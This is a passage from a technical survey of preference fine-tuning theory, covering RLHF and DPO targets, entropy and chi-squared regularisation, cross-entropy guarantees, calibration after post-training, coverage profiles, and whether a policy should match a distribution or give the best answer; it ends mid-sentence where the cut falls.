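With unlimited comparisons and the choice rule above, the reward model learns r(y) = γ log p*(y) plus a constant. The target of standard RLHF is then

p(y) ∝ π0(y) · p*(y)^(γ/β)

*Beyond RLHF* describes this as a dilemma. If β is fixed, the factor π0 remains no matter how many comparisons there are, so the policy stays biased towards the reference model. Statisticians usually weaken a regulariser as they collect more data, but as β tends to zero, the exponent γ/β grows without limit and the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward.

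The proposed correction adds γ times the policy's entropy H(π) to the objective:

(average of r(y) over π) + γ · H(π) − β · KL(π || π0)

= Σ π(y) {r(y) + β log π0(y) − (β + γ) log π(y)}

= constant − (β + γ) · KL(π || q)

where q(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/(β + γ)) · π0(y)^(β/(β + γ)). Substituting the learned reward gives

q(y) ∝ p*(y)^(γ/(γ+β)) · π0(y)^(β/(γ+β))

As β falls to zero, the exponents tend to 1 and 0, so q tends to p*. In the toy case with γ = 1, p* is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665):

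| β | Standard target (A, B, C) | KL from p* | Target with entropy term | KL from p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0.047 | (0.250, 0.320, 0.430) | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | C 99.993% of the time | 3.2 | (0.111, 0.262, 0.627) | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | practically always C | 41 | (0.092, 0.247, 0.661) | 0.00004 |

The correction helps when β is small, but at β = 1 it increases the error. Standard RLHF can also come very close to p* if the developer happens to choose the right β. In the toy case, β = 0.69 gives a forward KL of only 0.0002, because the reference model's log-probabilities fall almost linearly as the reward rises. With a reference model of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the best β leaves an error of 0.032.

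*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to β controlling both the weight of the reference model and the sharpness of the result. Using two coefficients, β and γ, lets a developer set these separately. The reference model's exponent is then β/(β + γ), and differences in reward are multiplied by 1/(β + γ). This separation is useful whether or not one believes in an ideal p*.

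Whether standard RLHF is biased depends on the choice rule. If annotators judge responses relative to the reference model, with the same β as the developer uses, the standard target is p* itself, and adding the entropy term would introduce bias. We can't tell which rule holds from comparisons collected with a single reference model, so we can't tell from them whether the entropy term is appropriate.

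### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already proposed the same objective with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. They call a policy *preference matching* if it is proportional to exp(r(y)), and ask which regulariser R(π(y)), added to the reward, makes such a policy optimal. Setting the derivative of Σ π(r + R(π)) to a constant, because the probabilities must sum to 1, gives

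r + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant

At a matching policy, r equals log π plus a constant. The terms R + πR′ are the derivative of πR, so

(πR)′ = constant − log π, and therefore R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

C₁ shifts the objective by a constant. So does C₂/π, because its average over π is C₂ times the number of responses. The only effective choice is −log π, whose average is the entropy. The KL penalty doesn't have this form, and Xiao and colleagues show that other f-divergences from the reference model don't remove the bias either.

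The plain version of preference matching failed on text. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B, a small language model, with standard RLHF gave a perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) of about 7. Preference matching gave 2,343.56, and the model no longer wrote readable sentences. The increase for Llama-2-7B was much smaller, from 5.48 to 7.15.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the number of meaningless texts. If only one text in 10³⁰⁰ is meaningful, the reward of a meaningless text must be about 690 lower than that of a meaningful one to make the two kinds of output equally likely. Training a reward model only on fluent responses doesn't teach it to score other texts that low. The reference model prevents this problem in standard RLHF, so its "bias" also contains most of the policy's information about language.

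To solve this, they apply −log π only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and the usual penalty, −log(π/π0), elsewhere. The theory is about whole responses, but they tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. No long response would have a probability that high, so in practice the rule presumably applies to single tokens.

To evaluate the method, they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared the policy's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, the average KL divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, but the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. An objective that ignores the reference model can be expected to lengthen responses somewhat, because long texts vastly outnumber short ones.

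The measure is also weak evidence of whether minority opinions survive, the concern that motivated the method. For most pairs, the reference model assigns a much higher probability to one of the two responses, partly because they differ in length. A model can express two opinions equally often and still assign very different probabilities to two particular sentences that express them.

### Do the corrected methods work better?

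*Beyond RLHF* tested convergence with 10 prompts and 10 possible responses to each, using between 32 and 65,536 comparisons and tuning β separately for each number of comparisons. The forward KL of standard RLHF levelled off above zero, while that of the reverse-KL method kept falling. This confirms the algebra, but in a very easy setting. The researchers drew the logits of both p* and π0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two distributions are almost uniform, coverage is nearly perfect and M is well below 1. The untrained reference model is already within about 0.01 of p* in KL divergence.

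They also trained Pythia models to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones on 600 test examples. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Standard method → proposed method | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO → PMLE | 47.3 ± 1.01 → 49.1 ± 1.43 | 55.6 ± 0.53 → 59.0 ± 0.74 |
| REBEL → preference distillation | 71.0 ± 1.26 → 73.8 ± 1.47 | 82.5 ± 0.93 → 83.9 ± 0.59 |
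| RLHF → reverse KL | 72.0 ± 0.67 → 73.0 ± 0.93 | 82.0 ± 0.92 → 84.0 ± 1.01 |

With three runs per method, none of the 2.8B differences is significant at the 5% level in a t-test, and the only clear difference on the larger model is between DPO and PMLE. Sampling 600 examples adds a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points to each win rate, although part of this cancels in comparisons if all methods were evaluated on the same examples. All six differences favour the proposed methods, so a small real advantage is plausible. The clearest result is that PMLE stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 31 compared with 64 on the smaller model. This is unsurprising because PMLE, unlike DPO, has an explicit KL penalty in these runs.

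In chat tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PMLE won 53.2% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 44.7% for DPO. PMLE led by only 1.4 points on Arena Hard, and DPO was marginally ahead on MT-Bench. *Beyond RLHF* gives no standard deviations for these results.

None of these scores shows that a policy recovered p*. If γ describes the annotators, it should be the same for every method, but the summarisation runs used 0.01 for PMLE and reverse KL and 0.1 for distillation. The DPO and PMLE models generated text at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token probability to the tenth power before renormalising, so GPT-4 judged samples from a sharper distribution than the trained one. The reverse-KL runs used β = 0.05, whereas the theorem assumes β = 0. With γ = 0.01, their target is π0^0.83 · exp(16.7r), which is close enough to RLHF's π0 · exp(20r) that one would expect similar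 results.

Entropy terms can also make training harder. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists unstable optimisation and limits on reward improvement among the drawbacks of entropy and KL regularisation.

### Guarantees about reward

A developer who cares about reward rather than p* can use a different kind of theorem. The main one in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* compares the trained policy with any other policy q:

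(average reward of q) − (average reward of π) ≤ constant · √(C(q) · log(N/δ)/n)

where C(q) is the average of q(y)/π0(y) over responses from q. This is another coverage coefficient, equal to 1 plus the chi-squared divergence in its usual form. It is 5 for the toy policy that always answers C and 1.63 for the one that swaps the probabilities of A and C.

C(q) measures how well the reward model's accuracy transfers to q. If the reward model's error on response y is e(y), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

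Σ q(y) |e(y)| ≤ √C(q) · √(Σ π0(y) e(y)²)

The second factor is small if the reward model is accurate on the reference model's responses. The reward model's scores are then also reliable for a policy with a small C(q). A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee reliable scores, because it uses the logarithm of the ratios, which shrinks large ones.

The paper's algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0), which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Its guarantee then depends only on the coverage of the policy one wants to match, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. In the toy case, the faulty response with an initial probability of one in a billion and a reward of 30 makes the worst coverage a billion, but C(q) for the policy that always answers C is still about 5. At β = 1, the KL target gives the faulty response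 99.97% of the probability, while the χPO target raises its probability only about 27-fold.

This protection makes the policy more conservative. At β = 1, the χPO target for A, B and C is (0.33, 0.33, 0.34), so a developer needs a smaller β to get the same improvement. The constant in the theorem also contains exp(2·Rmax), where Rmax is the range of the true reward. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* calls this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, because when one response almost always wins, it is hard to estimate the size of the reward gap from comparisons. But a reward range of 5 gives a factor of about 22,000, far less than the constants that come from the log-probabilities of long texts.

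Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, bound the shortfall in J itself. They prove that it shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of how many features the reward depends on, but their n counts prompts, not comparisons. They assume that the true reward of every response is known and is a linear function of fixed features, and that the training prompts cover almost all of these features, with a remainder that shrinks as 1/n. The result therefore describes how well a policy trained on some prompts does on others, rather than how many comparisons recover the target. If the features of the training prompts cover the whole space, a finite number of prompts identifies the reward parameters exactly, but only because the rewards contain no noise. The theorem also covers training by gradient ascent, but reaching the 1/√n rate takes n² steps with full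 gradients (a million for 1,000 prompts) and n⁴ with stochastic ones (a trillion).

### Comparing the policy's own responses

All the bounds so far on the number of comparisons assume a fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues show how much a developer gains by collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. Their target is p, the policy that maximises ordinary KL-penalised reward, and their policies are the reference model multiplied by the exponential of a linear function of features. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, annotators compare them, and DPO fits a new policy with the original π0 as the reference.

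The first batch must contain at least about κ comparisons, because the reference model rarely produces the responses that matter. The updated policy produces them more often, so the next batch is more informative. To estimate the parameters to within ε, a fixed dataset needs on the order of κ/ε² comparisons. The repeated procedure needs the larger of R²/ε² and κ · log(R/ε), where R bounds the size of the parameters. Ignoring constants, with κ = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the repeated procedure needs a million comparisons, compared with a hundred million for a fixed dataset. The calculation assumes that β is about 1/R and that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Collecting new human labels in every round is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model as the annotator, and the policy then converges to that model's preferences.

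Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen so that the comparisons are informative about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on κ. However, computing this distribution requires a separate optimisation for every prompt, and they leave open how to do this for large sets of prompts.

Repeated training can weaken the penalty for moving away from the original reference model, π0, if each round instead penalises divergence from the previous round's policy, as REBEL does. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after K rounds is proportional to π0(y) · exp(K · r(y)/β), the same as after a single run with β/K. In the toy case, ten rounds at β = 1 produce a model that answers C 99.993% of the time. Kim and colleagues avoid this by keeping π0 as the reference throughout, or by subtracting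 from the reward the part the policy has already learned, β log(π/π0).

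## When do results about cross-entropy training apply to preference fine-tuning?

Many theorems describe models that minimise cross-entropy on samples from a distribution, including how fast they converge and how far their probabilities can be trusted. Preference fine-tuning also uses cross-entropy, but not always in the form those theorems cover, and a theorem about one form can be false for another. Reward modelling and DPO minimise the cross-entropy of comparison labels. Filtered and weighted fine-tuning minimise the cross-entropy of responses that represent the target p. The RLHF objective contains a cross-entropy averaged over the policy's own responses.

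### Cross-entropy on comparison labels

The comparison loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), is the usual loss for a classifier that predicts which of two responses wins. Theorems about classifiers apply to it, but they cover the choices a model predicts, not the text it generates. For example, the DPO policy described earlier answers B 90% of the time but still correctly predicts choices between A and C.

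Even the weaker goal of ranking the compared responses correctly is guaranteed only under certain conditions. Each pair that the model ranks wrongly contributes at least log 2 = 0.693 to the loss, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs is at most the average loss divided by 0.693. This bound is weak when labels are noisy: if B beats A 73.1% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.582, and the bound allows an error rate of 84%. Bounds based on the *excess loss*, the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest achievable value, are more useful. If the reward model can represent any function, an excess loss of ε raises the ranking error by at most √(2ε) above its minimum, so an excess of 0.005 adds at most 10 percentage points.

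Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that this guarantee can fail when the class of reward models is restricted. Suppose annotators always prefer b to a, but no model in the class can separate their rewards by more than 0.01. The best model has a loss of 0.688, and a model that ranks the pair in the wrong order by the same margin has a loss of 0.698. The second model's excess loss is only 0.01, but its ranking error is 100%. If the largest possible separation is arbitrarily small for some pairs, the excess loss can be as small as we like while the error stays at 100%.

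Mohri and Zhong write that minimising the loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is true of the excess loss but not of the loss itself, because of the log 2 bound. The theorem also may not describe large language models. It assumes that some model in the class ranks each pair correctly. If a network can also scale up its outputs, as Mohri and Zhong later assume, it can make the gap between any two responses arbitrarily large, so no pair is hard to separate. The negative result better fits models that have bounded outputs or that training changes only slightly.

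The guarantee holds again if every model in the class separates every pair by a reward gap of at least m. Reversing a pair from +m to −m then raises its loss by exactly m when the label is certain, so the excess ranking error is at most the excess loss divided by m. With m = 0.5, an excess loss of 0.005 means at most one percentage point of excess ranking error. However, a continuous network can't keep such a margin everywhere. If it ranks a above b on one prompt and b above a on another, the reward gap must be zero somewhere between the two prompts.

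Mohri and Zhong therefore include the margin m in the loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m), and make m larger when the two responses differ more in meaning. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, their method correctly ranked 79.0% of dissimilar pairs and 73.4% of similar pairs, compared with 76.6% and 71.6% for DPO.

The margin gives a better guarantee about the order of responses, but it prevents training from recovering their probabilities. With m = 1, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a reward gap of 1.65 when the annotator's log-odds are 1, and at 2.88 when they are 2. As with IPO, the gaps in the toy case don't add up (1.65 + 1.65 is 3.30, not 2.88), so the fitted reward is no longer log p* plus a constant.

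### What a maximum-likelihood theorem needs

The other kind of cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) log π(y), equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the target. A standard proof for this case is short enough to show where each condition enters. A developer draws n independent responses from p and chooses, from a class of N policies that contains p, the one that gives these responses the highest probability. Define the overlap of a policy with the target as

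B(π) = Σ √(p(y) π(y))

which is 1 when the two are equal and smaller otherwise. When y comes from p, the average of √(π(y)/p(y)) is B(π), so the product of this ratio over n independent responses averages B(π)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds (N/δ) · B(π)ⁿ with probability at most δ/N. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore exceeds this limit for none of the N policies. For the chosen policy the product is at least 1, because the policy gives the data at least as much probability as p does. Hence

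1 − B(π) ≤ log(N/δ)/n

The total variation distance is at most √(2(1 − B(π))). For 1,000 policies and 10,000 responses, it is at most 0.045 with 95% confidence, however long the responses are.

The first step averages over p, so the responses must be drawn from p or weighted to correct for their true source. Weighting reduces accuracy. By a common rule of thumb, n weighted responses from the reference model are about as accurate as n / Σ [p(y)²/π0(y)] samples drawn directly from p. In the toy case, that is 57% of n at β = 1 and 20% at β = 0.1. With filtering, the responses that pass are exact samples from the filtered model, and n is the number that pass.

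The product also requires the same p for every response. If a developer repeatedly samples from the latest policy and weights by exp(r/β) without correcting for the change in sampling distribution, the target becomes more peaked each round. A yes-or-no filter doesn't have this problem as long as each fit is exact, because conditioning on passing twice gives the same distribution as conditioning once.

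The last step assumes that the class contains p and that training finds the best policy in it. If the class doesn't contain p, maximum likelihood still approaches the policy in the class with the lowest forward KL, under mild conditions, but that policy may be poor. In Dymetman's bigram experiment, it passed only 39% of the time. A finite bound on the forward KL also requires the policy to give some probability to everything the target produces. Otherwise the forward KL is infinite, even if the overlap is close to 1.

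| Method | Samples or weights from the target? | Does the target stay fixed? | Does the policy cover the target? | Is the target in the class? | Does optimisation succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes, the example answers | Yes | Formally, with a softmax | Unknown | Usually well enough to lower the loss |
| Filtered or weighted fine-tuning | Yes, but few useful ones if passes are rare or β is small | Yes, if the samples keep coming from π0 | As above, but π0 must also produce the target's responses often enough | Not for some filters | As above, with a risk of overfitting |
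| On-policy RLHF | No, the policy's own responses, without weights | Yes, if π0, r and β stay fixed | It can almost stop producing some responses | Unknown | Often not when β is small |
| DPO | No, labelled pairs | Yes, for a fixed dataset | The loss doesn't control responses that nobody compared | Unknown | No finite optimum if all labels for a pair agree |

Supervised fine-tuning comes closest to meeting the conditions, but its target is the distribution of responses from the people or models that wrote the examples. The theorems cover how well the policy imitates these writers, not whether they are worth imitating.

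### Cross-entropy on the policy's own responses

Reverse KL also contains a cross-entropy, with the roles of the two distributions exchanged:

KL(π || p) = −Σ π(y) log p(y) − H(π)

The first term is lowest when the policy always gives the target's most probable response. In the toy case at β = 1, it is 0.637 for a policy that always answers C and 1.004 for the target. Subtracting each policy's entropy, 0 and 1.004 respectively, gives 0.637 and 0, which reverses the order. A theorem about minimising cross-entropy would be misleading here, because only the entropy term prevents collapse.

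If KL(π || p) is zero, the policy equals the target, so everything true of a perfect maximum-likelihood fit is also true of the policy. This doesn't follow when KL(π || p) is only close to zero, because the forward KL, KL(p || π), is still infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the target can produce.

We can bound the forward KL by a multiple of the reverse KL if we also limit the ratio p(y)/π(y). When no response is more than 10 times as probable under the target as under the policy, the forward KL is at most 2.1 times the reverse KL. For a limit of 1,000, the factor is 6.0. The factor grows roughly as the logarithm of the limit, and for long texts this logarithm can be proportional to their length. On-policy training doesn't enforce such a limit, because it rarely samples the responses that would violate it.

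### Calibrated to what?

A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives 70% probability are correct 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A policy that fits p perfectly assigns the same probabilities as p, which need not be calibrated.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer 70% probability, and such answers are correct 70% of the time. If people prefer that answer, so that its reward is 1 higher than that of the alternatives, then at β = 0.5 its odds rise from 7:3 by a factor of e² ≈ 7.39, and its probability becomes 94.5%. A policy that fits this target exactly is therefore overconfident by 24.5 points.

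A reward that checks the truth doesn't remove the problem. Say the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other, and the policy can't tell the questions on which its favoured answer is right from those on which it is wrong. It must then give the favoured answer the same probability on all of them:

| Training | Probability of the favoured answer |
|---|---|
| Maximising J at β = 0.5 | 83.9% |
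| Maximising J at β = 0.1 | 99.2% |
| Forward KL to the filtered model, all questions weighted equally | 70% |
| One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 84.5% |

Under J, the favoured answer has an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.3, so its odds become (7/3) · exp(0.4/β). The filtered model always gives the correct answer, which is the favoured one on 70% of the questions, so cross-entropy is lowest when the policy gives the favoured answer 70% of the time. Rejection sampling does not preserve this frequency, because easy questions contribute more examples. It keeps 70% of the responses to questions where the favoured answer is right and 30% of the responses to questions where it is wrong, so favoured answers outnumber the others by 49 to 9.

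### Why cross-entropy produces calibration

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple argument that pretraining should leave a model calibrated, in a limited sense. Let p now be the distribution of training text, q the model, and S the set of texts to which q gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply the probability of every text in S by s and renormalise. The cross-entropy becomes

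L(s) = L(1) − p(S) log s + log[1 + (s − 1) q(S)]

and its derivative at s = 1 is q(S) − p(S). Kalai and colleagues call the size of this difference δ. If δ isn't zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss. For example, if q(S) = 0.8 and p(S) = 0.6, multiplying by 0.375 brings the model's figure down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.105. A network that can represent such a rescaling should have found it during training.

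This requires much less than the convergence theorem. The class need not contain p, and training only has to rule out one simple improvement. The conclusion is also weaker, since even a uniform distribution over all texts has δ = 0.

The same calculation for J shows what changes in RLHF. The derivative with respect to s is zero when

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π0(y)]

has the same average over the policy's responses inside S as over those outside it. How often the responses in S are true doesn't enter this condition, except through the reward.

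Kalai and colleagues use δ to relate calibration to false statements. Their argument turns the model into a classifier that calls a text valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid texts. The classifier's test set is half training text and half random errors. If the training text contains no errors, then

error rate of the model ≥ 2 · (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

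For a birthday that never appears in the training data, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". No classifier can do much better than chance at telling the right date from the wrong ones, so a calibrated model must often state a wrong one. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large if the training text usually states dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore treats errors as a natural result of fitting the training distribution, but not as inevitable after post-training. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) noted that post-training reduces false statements but makes calibration somewhat worse.

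Whether post-training makes a model admit uncertainty depends on the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of −2, which is worse than the 0 points for abstaining.

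### Calibration before and after post-training

A model can word the same answer in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one exact text is a poor measure of its confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 responses to each question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence would lower the cross-entropy. One such adjustment is to make the most common answer less likely whenever its share is 70%.

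To make the adjustment, the network must estimate how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that pretrained models would be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason first. The prediction largely held in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models were well calibrated at every size when they answered directly, but underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. In those cases, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the model's answers than its accuracy warranted.

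Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained one and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also went through DPO. This agrees with the theory, although a comparison within one model family can't separate the effects of the loss and the data. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that DPO doesn't use a proper loss, one whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are correct. More precisely, DPO's loss is proper for comparison labels, so it encourages calibrated predictions of which response people will choose, not of which answer is true.

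Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the predicted probabilities into ten bins and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Averages over the six models are:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
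|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 6.2 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 |

The effect varied widely. In the chat format, the error rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for Llama 3.1 70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 for Gemma 3 4B. The post-trained versions had been through several stages of training, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from preference data.

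Some of the overconfidence depends on the prompt. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked post-trained models whether a given answer was true, the models gave "true" 15.8 points more probability on average when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply than when it came from the user. Post-training also doesn't erase the information from pretraining. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions in a pretrained model's activations that control its stated confidence also control the post-trained version's confidence.

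Reinforcement learning can also train calibration directly if the reward depends on it. Suppose a model states a confidence c and loses (c − 1)² points when it is right and c² when it is wrong. Its expected score is highest when c equals its chance of being right. *CALIBER* (2026) combines calibration rewards with a correctness reward to train a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Such training calibrates the stated confidence, but the probabilities the model assigns to its answers may stay distorted.

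### Low cross-entropy and success after post-training

Post-training by reinforcement learning can only reinforce good responses that the model produces at least occasionally. Cross-entropy measures this poorly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure, the *coverage profile*. For a data distribution p and a model π, it is

Cov_k = probability, over responses y drawn from p, that p(y)/π(y) ≥ k

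Cov_k is the share of responses drawn from the data distribution p whose probability under the model π is at most 1/k of their probability under p, so a lower value is better. The forward KL is the average of log(p/π) over responses drawn from p, whereas Cov_k measures the tail of log(p/π).

Two models show how the measures can conflict. Suppose each question has one correct answer, and the data contain only correct answers. An "even" model gives the correct answer a probability of 61% on every question. An "uneven" model is always right on 95% of the questions but gives the correct answer a probability of only e⁻⁸, or 0.034%, on the rest.

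| Model | Forward KL | Cov₁₀₀ | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 | 0 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| Uneven | 0.4 | 5% | 95% | 95.2% |

The uneven model has the lower cross-entropy and does better with one attempt, but it does worse with 100. It is also a worse starting point for reinforcement learning on the hard questions, because 100 attempts at a hard question have only a 3% chance of producing a success to learn from.

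Low cross-entropy does give some guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_k ≤ KL(p || π)/(log k − 1)

for k above e. But the forward KL of a whole response tends to grow with its length. They construct a class of next-token models with a single parameter in which, for some target, the forward KL after training on n responses of H tokens is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. To bring the bound down to ε, k must be about exp(KL/ε). With a KL divergence of 5 and ε = 0.1, that is e⁵⁰ attempts.

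Coverage can be much better than this suggests. Suppose a rare response has probability 0.001 in the data distribution, and a developer estimates its probability from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples contains it, in which case maximum likelihood gives it probability zero and the forward KL is infinite. Even then, the model misses only 0.1% of the distribution. Chen and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. Each training response that is k times too rare under a model lowers the model's log-likelihood by log k relative to the true distribution, so a maximum-likelihood model can't underestimate many responses this badly. The resulting bound doesn't depend explicitly on response length, and part of it shrinks as k grows.

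Chen and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that learned to find paths in graphs. The forward KL fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large numbers of attempts, coverage predicted success better than the forward KL did. Nobody can compute the coverage profile of an ordinary dataset, because p(y) is unknown, so they propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. Each version is scored by the share of held-out responses to which another version gives at least k times as much probability, using whichever other version makes that share largest. The version with the lowest score wins. In the graph task, the tournament selected better models for repeated attempts than selecting by lowest forward KL did.

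The theorem assumes that the model class contains the data distribution and that the training data are drawn from that distribution, so it covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. It also shows that good coverage is necessary for picking the best of many samples. Chen and colleagues say only that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unclear.

A weaker statement about coverage does hold after RLHF, with the target p in place of the data distribution. If a set of responses has probability c under the target and at most c/k under the policy, then KL(π || p) is at least KL(Bernoulli(c/k) || Bernoulli(c)). A reverse KL of 0.01 therefore limits Cov₁₀₀ to about 1%, even though the forward KL can be infinite. Unlike the bound for maximum likelihood, this one hardly improves as k grows. It also constrains coverage little when β is small, because a policy can then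 nearly maximise J and still have a large reverse KL.

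## Should a fine-tuned model match a distribution or give the best answer?

A policy can nearly maximise J and still be far from the target p. Whether this matters depends on whether the developer wants responses that follow p or the best response the model can give. We can't use the identity behind p to choose between these aims, so Korbak and colleagues also argue from experiments.

### The double dissociation

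Korbak and colleagues argue that the divergence accounts for RLHF's success, and they describe their evidence as a *double dissociation*. In neuropsychology, the term refers to a pair of patients who have each lost an ability that the other has kept, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms. Researchers had already found that training for reward alone makes text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Generation with distributional control, which isn't reinforcement learning, also performs about as well as training with a KL-penalised reward.

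They accept that J is still an average reward if we define the reward as

r(y) + β [log π0(y) − log π(y)]

This reward contains the policy's own probability, so it changes whenever the policy does. Korbak and colleagues object that reinforcement learning gives no reason to choose it. But developers have a practical reason. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons, describing the reference model as "a language prior and a trust region". A trust region limits how far the policy may move.

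The two findings show that something must limit how far training maximises reward, but they don't explain why. If the goal is to match p, the penalty should help even when the reward is perfect. But if the penalty only protects against faulty rewards, it should matter less when a program can check the answers.

The findings also depend on the measure of success. The reference model is already fluent and varied, so measuring fluency and variety favours methods that stay close to it. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiment with formal proofs, a model trained using GRPO without a penalty lost variety but solved many more problems on its first attempt.

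The first finding has exceptions. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a reinforcement-learning update that has no KL penalty and doesn't collapse, even with unlimited exploration. The update moves each completion's logit to its initial value plus the reward, then stops. If two completions start out equally probable and have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy ends at 62% and 38%. The final policy is π0(y) · exp(r(y)) after normalisation, which is also the target distribution of J at β = 1. Whether training collapses therefore depends on the update rule as well as the objective.

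### Is a random answer ever the best one?

An average of rewards can't exceed the highest reward, so a policy that mixes several answers can't score higher on average than one that always gives the best. Someone who trusts the reward and needs one answer should therefore want a policy with no entropy. But Korbak and colleagues write that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we would not want a model that produces only the top-scoring text.

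In a footnote they concede that one might want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but they give two reasons to care about the distribution anyway. First, the distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, which makes the model safer to use when the stakes are high. Second, the single most probable output is often poor, and procedures that use the whole distribution find better ones. One such procedure samples many chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer, which doesn't help if the policy has collapsed onto one answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single sample is usually wrong, but the most common answer among 100 samples is almost always right.

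Both reasons are sound, but in each the distribution is used to find or qualify one good answer. The first also requires calibrated probabilities, and multiplying them by exp(r(y)/β) distorts that calibration.

Randomness has a clearer use when a model makes several attempts without access to the earlier ones. Suppose that exactly one of two methods solves a problem, and there is a 60% chance that it is the first. With a single attempt, the best policy is always to use the first method. With two independent attempts, that policy still succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing the first method with probability 0.6 on each attempt succeeds 76% of the time. A model with access to its first attempt doesn't need randomness, because it can try the other method if the first fails and so always succeed.

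The example also shows how to encourage variety directly, by rewarding a set of attempts if at least one succeeds. The task then determines the best mixture of answers. Staying close to a reference model trained on internet text is a less direct way to get ten different answers, because that model's variety includes its mistakes.

One reason to stay close to the pretrained distribution is that no reward is as trustworthy as the preceding argument assumes. The pretrained distribution contains knowledge and habits of reasoning that a reward model doesn't capture. If the policy stays near it, the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text, which is easier than judging arbitrary text. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained distribution is a prior and the reward is a noisy measurement, which isn't enough to justify discarding the prior. This is a good reason to keep the penalty, but it depends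 on the reward having errors, so it supports treating the penalty as a defence against those errors.

People disagree about whether a model should match a distribution or always give the best answer, even when the reward is perfect. The right choice depends on the product. For example, a model that simulates how a population would answer a survey has to reproduce the distribution of answers, while a route planner should return the shortest route every time.

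How developers choose β suggests that many of them think of the penalty as a limit on distance. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course, explains that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models didn't fix β. Its authors chose a target value for KL(π || π0) and adjusted β after each update:

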